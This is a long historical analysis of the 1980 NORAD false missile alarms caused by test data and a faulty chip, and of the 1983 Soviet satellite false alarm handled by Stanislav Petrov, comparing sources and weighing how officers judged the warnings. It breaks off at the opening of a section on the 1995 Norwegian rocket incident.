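Shulman lost the argument over the reply to Brezhnev's message. On 4 December an American official told the Soviet embassy that the message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and that American forces were under reliable control. Moscow answered that its concern had been "profound and natural".

Some accounts of the Soviet reaction claim more than the evidence supports. Smith writes that Soviet forces detected the American activity and raised their readiness, "nearly starting a real World War III". But Brezhnev's message of complaint refers only to "reports", and the archive considers it unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed anything before the newspapers reported the alarm. Smith also writes that the command centres notified the president, but Carter's note on Brown's memo contradicts this.

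### Test data after November 1979

Brown assured Carter that the ban on connecting the test computer without warning had made a repeat impossible. Less than four months later, test data entered the live system on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases.

On 5 March 1980, engineers were checking a new PAVE PAWS radar in California that was not yet in service. Two simulations ran without trouble. In a third, the radar's computer matched one simulated target to a real one and sent it to NORAD as genuine. NORAD convened a Missile Display Conference a minute after the simulation began and quickly recognised the mistake.

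The next day's test involved a warning satellite, NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. Someone in Colorado told the satellite ground station in Australia to throw a switch, but the switch ended up in the wrong position, so the station sent test data as real. The Joint Chiefs' staff blamed the operator in Australia, while William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, blamed the order from Colorado. The organisers had notified all participants 72 hours in advance and turned on lights to show a test was in progress, so everyone involved learned of the problem immediately.

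These errors were much smaller than the one in November, but they entered the system at a point where they were harder to detect. In November the false data were in NORAD's computers, and officers could expose them by checking what the sensors were sending. In March the false data came from a radar site and a satellite station, so an officer comparing NORAD's display with the direct feed from either one could have found the same false report in both. Knowing about the tests was people's main protection in March. Perry immediately sent an assistant secretary, Gerald Dinneen, to NORAD to look for further corrections.

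NORAD eventually got the separate computers it had asked for before the alarm. The General Accounting Office put the cost of the test site at $16 million. The site was in Colorado Springs, outside Cheyenne Mountain, and its equipment could do the same work as the 427M. Its purpose was to develop and test software, including tests that deliberately overloaded it, though Forden describes the site as a place to train operators. The auditors expected the site to prevent another alarm like November's, because NORAD would no longer test software on the live system.

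Even with a separate test site, some simulations had to run on the live network, because checking a radar or rehearsing with several command posts requires using the real radar or command posts. In 1980 the Air Force also set up a unit to keep test data apart from real data during these tests and exercises. Smith reports that the unit now oversees about 150 test and exercise configurations a year and keeps all participants on a shared voice call so that each knows what the others are doing.

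## The 1980 chip failure: missile counts that made no sense

The false attack of November 1979 followed a script written to look real. The next false alarms, in May and June 1980, came from a fault in NORAD's communications equipment that put stray digits into its messages to other command posts. The number of missiles on their displays changed from minute to minute and differed from post to post. Officers rejected the numbers, even though some were as large as expected in a first strike.

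### A line check in the format of an attack report

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. Hart and Goldwater explain that these went to SAC, the Pentagon, the alternate centre at Fort Ritchie and the Canadian headquarters in Ottawa, on the circuits that would carry news of a real attack. The messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the numbers of ICBMs and SLBMs, which meant that NORAD was reporting no missiles.

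Using the real format tested the whole path to the display, not just the wire. But only the zeros distinguished a line check from a warning, so a wrong digit that would merely have garbled an ordinary test message appeared as a missile attack.

A communications multiplexer assembled the messages. It took results from NORAD's main computer, formatted them for the communications line and added information that the receiving post needed to interpret them. In testimony in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD's) Attack Warning Systems* (1981), Richard DeLauer, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, quoted a Pentagon statement that located the fault on a circuit board connecting the multiplexer's minicomputer to the line. An integrated circuit on that board generated false digits and added them to the messages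 after the main computer had done its work correctly.

The false digits were mostly 2s. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Carter on 7 June that random 2s had entered what should have been a string of zeros. The National Security Archive gives the example of a count of 000 becoming 002 or 200. The command post that received the 2s and their positions in the message also varied at random.

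NORAD's own display received its data by a different route and never showed a false missile. NORAD's staff also couldn't see what they were sending to everyone else. If an officer at SAC called to ask about two hundred missiles, NORAD could truthfully answer that it had no sign of any, but it couldn't explain why SAC was seeing them.

Newspapers traced the alarms to a 46-cent chip. According to the archive's summary, Scott Sagan objects that blaming a cheap part hides the weakness in the design. In 1981, the General Accounting Office similarly attributed the failures to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. Chips fail in any large computer system, and this one could raise an alarm only because of the message it was corrupting. NORAD later changed the format of the line check and added automatic checks on the messages it sent.

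### The numbers on the displays

The best-known alarm, on 3 June, was the second of three. The first, on 28 May, was over in seconds, and the public learned of it only when the National Security Archive published Brown's memo in 2012. The counts below come mainly from that memo. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura 1980), a NORAD talking paper, records which displays stayed blank, and Hart and Goldwater identify some of the missile types.

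| Alarm | SAC | Pentagon (NMCC) | Fort Ritchie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 missiles, for six seconds | Nothing | 9,000 missiles, about as briefly |
| 3 June, at the start | 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3 June, after 6 minutes | 2,020 missiles, apparently from BMEWS data | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3 June, after 12 minutes | Not recorded | 200 submarine missiles, then 220 ICBMs that had "already impacted" | Nothing |
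| 6 June, within seconds | 2,000 ICBMs | 6 missiles | 2,020 missiles |

Brown did not say which post displayed the 220 ICBMs, but he mentioned them right after the Pentagon's count of 200, so the Pentagon is the most likely place. According to Budura, the Pentagon had also displayed some missiles four minutes before SAC's first count on 3 June. The system classified those as no threat.

SAC's count rose from 2 to 200 in 18 seconds. The display then cleared for a time before the 2,020 appeared.

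### What the digit 2 does not explain

Stray 2s explain most of these numbers, including 2, 200, 220, 2,000 and 2,020, but not the 9,000 missiles shown at Fort Ritchie on 28 May or the 6 shown at the Pentagon on 6 June. In the standard binary codes for decimal digits, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so one bit stuck at the wrong value would turn zeros into 2s. Turning a 0 into a 6 or a 9 takes two wrong bits. If NORAD's messages used such a code, either the circuit sometimes failed in another way or something else corrupted those two counts.

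Just after the 3 June alarm, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter in *Missile Warning Incident* that nobody yet knew what had triggered the displays. He added that the "mysteries in this incident", and in other recent ones, had disturbed the Defense Department enough for it to order a review of the whole system. NORAD studied its data recordings, installed software meant to catch the error and returned its computers to their 3 June configuration.

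The false counts came back on the afternoon of 6 June, and the new software did not stop them. Hart and Goldwater say that NORAD was deliberately trying to reproduce the error and succeeded. Brown's memo, written the next day, describes the event only as a recurrence that the software had missed. Both accounts could be accurate, because NORAD was trying to reproduce the error by running the computers in the same configuration, and nobody could choose when the fault would appear.

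Five weeks later, on 12 July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had tested the suspect circuit and could not make it fail a second time. Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The National Security Archive notes that this conflicts with the Senate report and suggests that the first attempt to reproduce the fault may have worked and later ones failed. An intermittent fault could behave like this, particularly if it depended on temperature, voltage or timing inside the working system.

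Engineers also looked for a reason the chip would fail. They found silver tarnish on its pins, but four separate analyses, including one by the manufacturer, Texas Instruments, concluded that the tarnish had not contributed. Ford Aerospace, which did one of the four analyses, still named the chip as the cause of the June alarms. The Pentagon publicly expressed "high confidence" in this explanation, and a task force of outside experts gave it a "high probability".

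Good circumstantial evidence points to the chip. Budura recorded that NORAD's computers were in the same configuration in all three alarms, which suggests the fault lay in a part that was in use each time. DeLauer testified in May 1981 that the system had run without flaw since returning to service the previous November. But by then NORAD had also changed its messages and added checks, so we can't tell from those months which step cured the problem. The chip remains the most likely cause, although two of the counts are unexplained.

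### Why officers did not believe the counts

Air Force personnel told Senate investigators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. In *False Missile Alerts*, a second memo to Carter, Brown (1980) says this took two to three minutes. Hart and Goldwater list three observations that led to the conclusion.

1. The sensors had detected no missiles.
2. The displays did not follow any logical sequence that a missile launch would produce.
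3. Different command posts were receiving significantly different indications.

The lack of sensor detections was the strongest of these grounds, and officers could check it at once. The direct feeds to SAC and the Pentagon should have shown submarine missiles within minutes of launch. SAC had no direct feed from BMEWS, so it could not check the radar data on which the count of 2,020 missiles was supposedly based, but it didn't need to, because the satellites should have detected two thousand launches well before any of the missiles came within range of BMEWS. Brown wrote that the boards showing the computer's counts also displayed sensor readings, and that the absence of such readings made duty officers aware "from the beginning" that the alarm was probably false.

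Brown had reason to stress how soon the doubts began, because he was reassuring Carter, who had already complained about the handling of the 1979 alarm. But a fact sheet prepared for Carter two days after the event, available from the National Security Archive, also reports that the directly connected sensors showed no sign of an attack throughout.

Hart and Goldwater give no example of the illogical sequence, but the recorded counts include several. SAC's display showed submarine-launched missiles that increased a hundredfold in 18 seconds and then vanished, which real missiles in flight would not do. The Pentagon's display then showed 220 ICBMs landing about a quarter of an hour after the first warning of any kind, which is only half an ICBM's flight time. If 220 warheads had already landed on the United States, the duty officers would have had other evidence of it.

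Officers could discover the third ground only by telephoning other posts. An officer at SAC who looked only at SAC's display on 3 June saw a large attack and could not tell that Fort Ritchie's display was blank. Once the posts compared displays, the contradiction was plain, because NORAD was supposed to be sending them all the same report. The comparison might not have exposed the error if the stray digits had entered before the equipment prepared a separate message for each post. Every display could then have shown the same false number, as in November 1979.

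None of the three grounds required a judgement about the size of the attack. Officers could reject a report because it disagreed with another, without any idea of how many missiles the Soviet Union would choose to fire. This is easy to miss because the inconsistent data in 1980 were missile counts. The counts were suspicious because they changed and conflicted, though many of them would have been believable alone.

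The count of 200 submarine missiles was close to the number in the realistic 1979 test scenario. The total of 2,020 is near the 2,200 missiles that meant an all-out attack in Robert Gates's account of the 3 a.m. call. Only the count of 9,000 at Fort Ritchie looks too large. It is more than three times the number of major missiles and bombers the United States had in 1968, and it disappeared before anyone had to judge it. Two missiles could not have disarmed the United States, but a submarine attack on command posts might well have begun with only a few.

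A check of size alone would therefore have given answers as erratic as the displays. On 6 June an officer at the Pentagon would have seen six missiles and judged them too few for a first strike, while an officer at SAC would have seen two thousand at the same moment, from the same equipment, and found them believable.

The three grounds also support different conclusions. The illogical sequence and conflicting displays showed that something was wrong with the data, but a real attack could still have been under way. Only the lack of sensor detections was evidence that no missiles were in the air. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had recognised the data as false, and they asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that arrived while they were still searching for the source of the stray data. They doubted that anyone could write a checklist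 for every such case. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real attack.

### Engines started on both days

SAC began preparing its aircraft before the command posts had finished checking. On 3 June its senior controller sounded the alarm within two minutes of the first false count. The crews of all the bombers and tankers on alert, and of the aircraft that would command the force after an attack, went to their planes and started the engines. SAC's commander soon had the crews shut down the engines but stay on board. They returned to their barracks 33 minutes after the alarm began.

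The standing instruction was to alert the bomber and tanker force on any indication of missile attack. Brown told Carter that SAC would do this even when it knew the data were ambiguous. In his memo of 13 June, he explained that SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times in the 1950s and 1960s, but by 1980 it trusted the warning system enough to keep them on the ground. Bombers on the ground survive only if they can take off before missiles arrive, so SAC had to raise their readiness on any warning, "however unlikely" it might later turn out to be.

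Hart and Goldwater agreed that starting the engines was prudent. Senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions before any attack. On this view, whether the missile count was believable hardly mattered in the first two minutes, because the precaution was minor and delay could have meant losing the whole bomber force.

The argument is less convincing for 6 June. By then everyone involved knew that NORAD's equipment had sent false counts three days earlier. The command centres had also set up a permanent secure telephone link so that they could override false displays immediately. SAC still sounded its alarm two minutes after the false counts appeared. About a minute and a half later, NORAD formally assessed that no attack was under way.

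SAC kept its crews on alert that day for 17 minutes in all, until about 13 minutes after the conference call ended. It may have been waiting for the false counts to stop, since Budura's timeline shows that they kept reaching the displays until about three minutes before SAC stood down.

After the June alarms, SAC changed the instruction. Under most conditions, its duty officer now had to compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors before alerting the force. According to Budura, an alert now required medium or high confidence from NORAD, or direct sensor data showing an attack.

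On 3 June, the president's airborne command post also taxied into position for take-off near Washington. By then the submarine missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's display, and the senior watch officer told the crew to stay where they were. The Pacific Command's equivalent, Blue Eagle, took off and stayed in the air for several hours. Unlike in November, NORAD launched no fighters. The New York Times reported that missile crews had gone on higher alert and that submarine crews had received word of the alarm, but the Pentagon's fact sheet does not mention either.

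Some officials gave their superiors a shorter duration for the false alarms. Bartholomew (1980) told Secretary of State Edmund Muskie in a State Department memo, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, that each had lasted about three minutes. Officers needed roughly that long to recognise the data as false, but the 3 June alarm lasted about half an hour, counting from the first false display to the end of SAC's alert.

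Accounts also differ on how dangerous the alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States come close to starting a nuclear war. The General Accounting Office said the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". According to the National Security Archive, Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko raised the alarms with the American ambassador in Moscow, and the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, asked Muskie about them. Muskie answered that the false signals created no danger of war because people would assess them before acting.

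### A conference about data nobody believed

The Threat Assessment Conference is the hardest part of 3 June to explain, because such a call was meant for threats that NORAD's commander considered possible. The duty officer at the Pentagon opened a Missile Display Conference 14 minutes into the alarm, after his own display began to show missiles. NORAD judged the information false soon afterwards. In Budura's timeline, the false counts ended four minutes into that call, apparently because NORAD turned off its outgoing data. About six minutes later, the duty officer still raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference, although none of the command posts believed there was a threat.

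Hart and Goldwater say he used the conference "as a way of terminating the incident", by ensuring that all parties knew there was no threatening activity. This makes some sense. Bomber crews were still sitting in their aircraft, the displays had changed several times, and the posts did not know where the numbers were coming from. A formal assessment from NORAD, delivered to everyone on one call, could settle the matter where separate telephone conversations had not.

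Brown's account to Carter was different. He said that the call moved up a level after the display showed 220 ICBMs as already landed, and that the participants then asked NORAD for an assessment. This suggests that the officers were responding to a worsening display more than trying to close the matter. The two versions are compatible if the duty officer was privately sure that the data were false but thought that a display of 220 missile impacts needed a formal answer from someone senior. Neither version explains why the display conference could not have provided that answer, since a judgement from NORAD's commander was enough to end such a conference.

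Raising the level to a Threat Assessment Conference was meant to end the confusion, but it also briefly added to it. The conference automatically set off steps to protect American forces, including the launch of the Pacific command aircraft. Budura puts that launch about two minutes before NORAD's formal statement that there was no attack, while Hart and Goldwater say the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Budura may have recorded the order to launch, and the senators the take-off. During the same few minutes, according to Budura, the Atlantic Command reported indications of submarine missiles, although no sensor had detected any.

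Three days later, on 6 June, the Pentagon handled almost the same data without convening a Threat Assessment Conference. The duty officer opened a Missile Display Conference two minutes after the first false counts, NORAD gave its assessment of "no" confidence, and the call ended within about four minutes of the start of the alarm. A White House memo written that day confirms that the alarm went no higher, so the General Accounting Office was probably mistaken in listing a Threat Assessment Conference for 6 June. Officers had the advantage of having seen the fault before. But the evidence against an attack was no better than on 3 June, when the sensors also showed no attack and the alarm lasted half an hour.

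## The 1983 satellite alarm: too few missiles for a first strike

The false report in 1983 came from a sensor, unlike the false counts of 1980, which American officers could reject because the sensors had detected nothing. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a computer processing data from a Soviet warning satellite reported that the United States had launched a missile, and within minutes it reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the Serpukhov-15 control centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later gave several reasons, the best known being that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. In the fullest account of the night, however, he had already rejected the warning when the computer had reported only one missile.

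### Sunlight at the edge of the Earth

The Soviet network of warning satellites, Oko (Russian for "eye"), formally entered service in December 1982. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), each satellite circled the Earth every 12 hours, at altitudes from 1,200 to about 32,000 kilometres, and once a day reached its highest point over northern Europe. From there, the American missile fields appeared at the very edge of the Earth's visible disc.

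This grazing view set a rising missile against black space and also used the atmosphere as a filter. Missile exhaust is rich in water vapour and carbon dioxide, which glow strongly at certain infrared wavelengths. The same gases in the cold lower atmosphere absorb sunlight at those wavelengths. Light from the edge of the Earth crosses a long stretch of this air, so reflections from the ground and low cloud should fade before they reach the satellite's sensor. The air also hid the missile until it had climbed at least 10 to 15 kilometres, which delayed the warning by about a minute.

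Sunlight reflected from high clouds could get past this filter because the clouds float above most of the absorbing air. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, which weakens it, but at certain angles they can reflect a concentrated beam in one direction, like a mirror. Near the equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up at such an angle. Forden and colleagues calculated that the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was approaching its highest point when the alarm sounded. A line from it to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, extended into space, would have pointed at the sun. They suggested that high clouds above Malmstrom reflected the sunlight one after another, and that the warning system registered each bright patch as another launch.

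They called this explanation a guess, and the clouds are the least certain part of it. Other evidence broadly supports it. Podvig reports that a Soviet commission blamed the software for processing the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. Petrov compared the cause to a child playing with a "vanity mirror", according to Time's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017). Arms Control Wonk (2008) published a satellite image taken when the sun, Earth and satellite were almost in line. Clouds near the Earth's edge look much brighter in that image than clouds in another image taken at local noon.

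The reconstruction explains the brightness better than it explains the computer's mistake. American warning systems compared each bright spot with readings taken ten seconds before and after, and discarded most of those that had stayed in place, because clouds, unlike missiles, hardly move. Forden and colleagues thought Soviet computers could in principle filter their data in a similar way, but did not establish what the software did in 1983. According to a case study by Chatham House, a British research institute, Petrov checked readings from other Oko satellites and found that they matched the warning. That would also be hard to reconcile with the reconstruction, because a reflection that depended on one satellite's exact position should not have affected several. But the other detailed accounts mention only one satellite reporting launches, so the case study may be wrong about this check.

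The Soviet Union later gained a second view of the same missile fields. According to Forden and colleagues, in 1984 it apparently began dedicating a satellite over the eastern Atlantic as a backup, in geostationary orbit like the American ones. The two Soviet viewing angles were so different that sunlight could not dazzle both satellites at once.

The second satellite is only weak evidence for the sunlight explanation. The same article dates the first use of that Atlantic position to 1983 and gives a possibly more important reason for the new generation of satellites, which was to watch the oceans for missiles launched from American submarines. Engineers had almost certainly begun work on these satellites before the alarm.

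### Fifteen minutes past midnight

Hoffman (2011) interviewed Petrov and gives the most detailed account in *The Dead Hand*. Petrov was 44 and deputy chief of the department for combat algorithms. He normally worked as an analyst in a nearby building, fixing and adjusting the warning software, and served a shift as commander twice a month to keep up with the system. Hoffman and Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, both write that the shift during which the alarm occurred began on the evening of 26 September, which would put the alarm on the 27th. Most other accounts place the alarm in the early hours of the 26th, so the shift probably began on the 25th.

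The satellite on watch was the most sensitive in the fleet. A satellite usually picked up 15 or 20 objects for the computer to compare with the known characteristics of a rocket flare, but that night this one picked up more than 30. The missile fields would pass from daylight into twilight during the shift, and the operators knew that dusk often confused the system.

At 12:15 a.m. a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". A light on the wall map marked one American missile base, and the display rated the report's reliability as high. Petrov ordered the operators to check the system, but a full check would take ten minutes. Other specialists, who were watching images from the satellite's optical telescope, saw no missile. The images were so dim that the specialists had to sit in a dark room for two hours before they could make them out.

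Petrov thought American safeguards made an accidental or unauthorized launch of a single missile very unlikely. One missile was also not a sensible way to begin a war. He telephoned the duty officer at the headquarters of the warning system and said, "I am reporting to you: this is a false alarm."

He was still on the line when the panel showed a second launch, then a third, a fourth and a fifth. The display changed to "MISSILE ATTACK", and the system automatically sent an alert to higher command posts. Petrov repeated that the alarm was false.

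Petrov told the story differently thirty years later, in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). He said he sat frozen while the count rose to five and only then telephoned to report a malfunction. The article's introduction says he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but the same article describes his telephone call. Forden also writes that Petrov refused to pass on the alert, when in fact he refused to confirm it.

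The order of events affects how strong Petrov's argument about size is. If Hoffman is right, Petrov first applied it to one missile, and the next four reports could have made him doubt it. A large attack might also begin with a count rising from one to five within minutes. The phrase "only five missiles" relies on hindsight, because nobody in the control room could know that the count would stop at five.

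### Petrov's reasons

Petrov gave at least six grounds in interviews over the years, and they were not equally useful in the first few minutes.

| Ground | Petrov's reasoning | Value in the first minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The United States would open a war with a massive strike | Limited, because the count was still rising |
| New system | The satellites had entered service before they were ready and had malfunctioned before | A reason to doubt any alarm, including a true one |
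| Too much certainty | The alert had passed 28 or 29 checks, which he doubted was possible | A sign of a computer fault, though a real launch should also pass the checks |
| No visual sighting | Specialists watching the satellite images saw no missile | The most direct evidence, though the images were dim |
| No radar detection | Ground radars had not confirmed a launch | Almost none, because missiles would not yet have come into view |
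| Politics | A sudden attack was unlikely even at a tense time | A general reason for doubt, which many Soviet leaders did not share |

Most later accounts put the small number of missiles first among Petrov's reasons for dismissing the alarm. Forden quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles", and Physics Today calls this the main reason he gave. But for the second telephone call, when the count had reached five, Hoffman gives only the system's past faults, the lack of a visual sighting and the lack of radar detections as reasons. In Podvig (2025), *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Petrov likewise reports the alarm as false after the visual check fails to confirm it. The small count clearly influenced him, but he might not have dismissed the warning if the specialists had seen a missile.

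Accounts of the visual check also differ. Hoffman describes a separate telescope on the satellite, while Podvig refers to a picture from the satellite's sensors. Chatham House says bad weather prevented any visual confirmation. If the specialists had a clear view and saw nothing, that was evidence against a launch, but if cloud blocked their view, Petrov could learn very little from the check. In either case, the picture came from the satellite that had raised the alarm, so it was less independent than a radar would have been.

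The accounts also disagree about the radars. *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (The Times of Israel, 2015), an Associated Press interview, reports that the radars' failure to confirm a launch influenced Petrov's decision because he trusted them more than the satellites. Hoffman points out that it was probably too early for them to detect anything. Radar alone might not have detected a missile until the last seven to ten minutes of its roughly 35-minute flight. The lack of detections became good evidence later, while Petrov waited to learn whether he had been right. He told the BBC that he felt relief only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened.

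Petrov said the strength of the computer's conclusion made him suspicious. Hoffman reports that its reliability was rated "high", while the BBC and Time say the rating was the highest possible. According to Chatham House, the console showed a 3, the top rating, which Petrov thought the system could not technically produce under those conditions. As a software specialist, he could treat an unusually high rating as a sign of a fault, whereas an officer who knew only what the rating meant would have had reason to believe it.

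Petrov privately thought little of the party leaders, and he did not believe that either superpower would start a nuclear war. This belief was at odds with the mood in Moscow. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, feared a surprise attack that would destroy the leadership. A year later, in a letter published by the National Security Archive (2018), the head of the KGB still described the agency's most important task as "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike".

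This evidence did not make Petrov certain, and in interviews with the BBC, the Associated Press and Time he put the chances at 50-50. If he thought the odds were even, the consequences of a mistake may have decided the matter, but he also contradicted himself about this. He told Time in 2015 that he had not wanted to be responsible for starting a third world war. He told the Associated Press that year that he had had no time to think about that and had needed only to decide how reliable the computer's information was.

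No record from the night can settle these differences. Petrov did not write down events as they happened, and the investigators reprimanded him for it. In Hoffman's account, he had the telephone in one hand and an intercom microphone in the other. The alarm stayed secret until the early 1990s, when Yuri Votintsev, the former commander of the Soviet missile-defence forces, disclosed it, so Petrov's known explanations date from years after the event. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) reprints one of the earlier ones, in which he said simply that he had "a funny feeling in my gut".

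### Overruling the computer

By the time Petrov picked up the telephone, a computer had classified the signals as missile launches. In a 2022 post on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig notes that the designers were particularly proud of having computers make this assessment instead of people. Petrov told the BBC that his instructions clearly required the decision to be based on the computer's readings, and that the specialists who watched the images were only a support service.

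The computer also classified attacks by size. Podvig lists three levels of alarm: a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch. He thinks the system may have sent the more serious alarms up the chain automatically, leaving command centres to assess them afterwards. If so, an alarm with a higher count would have spread faster, before anyone had considered whether the count was believable.

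Podvig thinks the alarm passed automatically through the whole chain to the central command post of the General Staff, but this is not certain. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) also reports automatic alerts to the General Staff. In 2000, Forden and colleagues had said only that this was possible, noting that Petrov seemed to remember the General Staff calling him for more information. If Podvig is right, Petrov could not have kept the alarm to himself, and his contribution was to send a human assessment contradicting it up the same chain.

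Petrov believed another officer would have confirmed the attack. He told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, while he had a civilian education. Chatham House adds that he was covering for a sick colleague and had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. Few duty officers would have known as much about the system's weaknesses.

Another Soviet malfunction suggests that ordinary officers could also distrust a machine, and that Petrov was less unusual in this than his own account implies. In the mid-1970s, according to Podvig, a fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. All but one recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it. The comparison is imperfect, since those officers were not judging a reported attack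 and could consult other centres.

### Would a confirmed alarm have led to war?

Petrov has become known as the man who saved the world. That claim depends on two assumptions: that his superiors would have believed him if he had confirmed the attack, and that the Soviet Union would then have fired its missiles before any warhead exploded. The BBC makes both assumptions when it describes a retaliatory strike as "almost certain" in the political climate of 1983.

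Podvig disputes both, although he praises Petrov's decision. After the alarm left Serpukhov-15, three higher command centres would have assessed it, the last of them the General Staff's. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised it as false. If all three had believed it, the leadership would at most have issued a "preliminary command". The Soviet missile force was physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime, and this command would have enabled it to do so. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leadership decided whether to launch.

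This procedure followed from a decision about strategy. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, rival missile designers argued over how the Soviet Union should use its forces, a dispute known as the "small civil war". A government commission considered launch on warning and rejected it in favour of riding out an attack before retaliating. In the early 1980s the country began moving towards launching while an attack was still in progress, but Podvig maintains that this too required explosions before any launch.

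Soviet planners had a practical reason to wait, because radars on the country's own borders detected missiles late. Hoffman writes that satellites could give the leaders an extra ten or twelve minutes, while Podvig argues that they added no time for a decision. The difference depends on whether the leaders were expected to trust a satellite warning without radar confirmation. If they needed confirmation, they had to wait for the radar anyway. They could use the extra minutes only by acting on the satellite warning alone, and in 1983 that warning was false.

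Earlier mistakes offer some support for Podvig's view. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran a training programme for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The programme simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the missiles were due to land. In March 1979, a radar system mistook a simulated American missile, used for calibration, for a real one. Neither alarm started the procedure for a retaliatory launch. The 1978 case shows that a higher command could catch a mistake but could take most of the available time to do so.

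Some specialists have described Soviet policy differently. Blair (2014) wrote that the Soviet Union followed the United States in adopting launch on warning, which allowed it to fire when satellites and radars indicated an attack. Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian major general and expert on the country's nuclear forces, listed first strike, launch on warning and retaliation as the three types of strike that emerged during the Cold War.

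Part of this disagreement may come from translation. The Russian term *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* roughly means "retaliatory-meeting strike". Podvig translates it as launch under attack and says it required explosions, but other writers use "launch on warning" for what may be the same option. Dvorkin's middle category could be the one that Podvig describes. That would not resolve the dispute with Blair, who refers explicitly to launching on sensor data.

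Dvorkin also told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would have waited for radars to confirm the attack before retaliating. Waiting for radar confirmation is a weaker safeguard than waiting for explosions, because radars can make mistakes too. But it would have been enough in 1983, since the radars would have had no missiles to track. Podvig and Dvorkin disagree about the policy but reach the same conclusion about Petrov's alarm.

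There are reasons to be less sure than Podvig. He acknowledges that the Soviet system technically allowed a launch on warning data alone, and that almost no documents about Soviet nuclear accidents are available. His account of the procedure relies heavily on a book by the command-and-control specialist Valery Yarynich and on his own interview with Gennady Khromov, who recalled the history of the Soviet strategic forces. He writes that there is no evidence the General Staff considered acting on the alarm, but this may be partly because so few records are available. He also co-wrote the 2000 article that called the incident "all but disastrous", though by 2025 he considered its danger "somewhat exaggerated".

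A preliminary command would have been dangerous even without a launch. It would have removed the physical barrier that normally kept Soviet missiles from firing and authorized at least one reserve command post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Podvig notes that the leaders did not need overwhelming evidence to issue such a command, because it was not an order to fire. A confirmation from Petrov could have made the leaders, who already feared an attack, more likely to issue it.

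The claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is therefore probably wrong. The alarm could have caused one only if several command centres had accepted it and the leadership had launched missiles before radar confirmed an attack or any warheads exploded. Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the attack. Petrov didn't know either, and he could not have counted on others to correct him.

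### If the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches

Forden argues that the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake if sunlight had produced reports of hundreds of launches instead of five. The number depended on how many patches of cloud caught the light and how the software counted them, neither of which had anything to do with American intentions. *Arms Control Wonk* suggested that a storm front moving obliquely across the edge of the Earth might be one way for weather to cause a false alarm. No one has shown that a single alignment could produce hundreds of separate detections, but the sunlight explanation does not limit the count to five.

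Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was that it showed too few missiles, since his training had taught him to expect a massive strike. A report of hundreds of missiles would have given him a reason to believe it instead. The system might also have classified the alarm as a massive launch and sent it to the General Staff before he could comment.

If the system had reported hundreds of missiles, Petrov's other reasons for doubt would still have applied. The satellites would have been just as new, and the specialists should have been even less likely to miss hundreds of missiles than one. According to Chatham House, Petrov also doubted that an American attack would come from a single base. Reflections confined to the clouds above Malmstrom would have made all the missiles appear to come from one place, and a count higher than the number of silos there would have been impossible.

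Some minutes later, the radars should have been able to detect a real attack, and they would have found nothing. American officers had dismissed a display of 1,400 missiles in 1979 on similar evidence, but they could check their satellites at once because the error was in a computer. In 1983 the satellite was the source of the error, so Soviet officers would have had to wait for the radars with a believable attack on their screens. In Forden's scenario, Petrov would have been much more likely to confirm the alarm, and the leadership somewhat more likely to issue a preliminary command. The scenario leads to a mistaken launch only if Soviet leaders were willing to act on satellite data alone, and Forden suggested that they may have been reluctant to start a war because of a warning from a new and untested system.

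## The 1995 Norwegian rocket: a single missile and its path

On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a single rocket, which scientists had launched from an island off northern Norway. Russian planners had considered an attack that would begin with one missile, so the small number alone was not reassuring, even though Petrov had thought five missiles too few to start a war. The best evidence is that officers dismissed the threat because the rocket was heading north over the Arctic, away from Russia.

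### A larger rocket than usual

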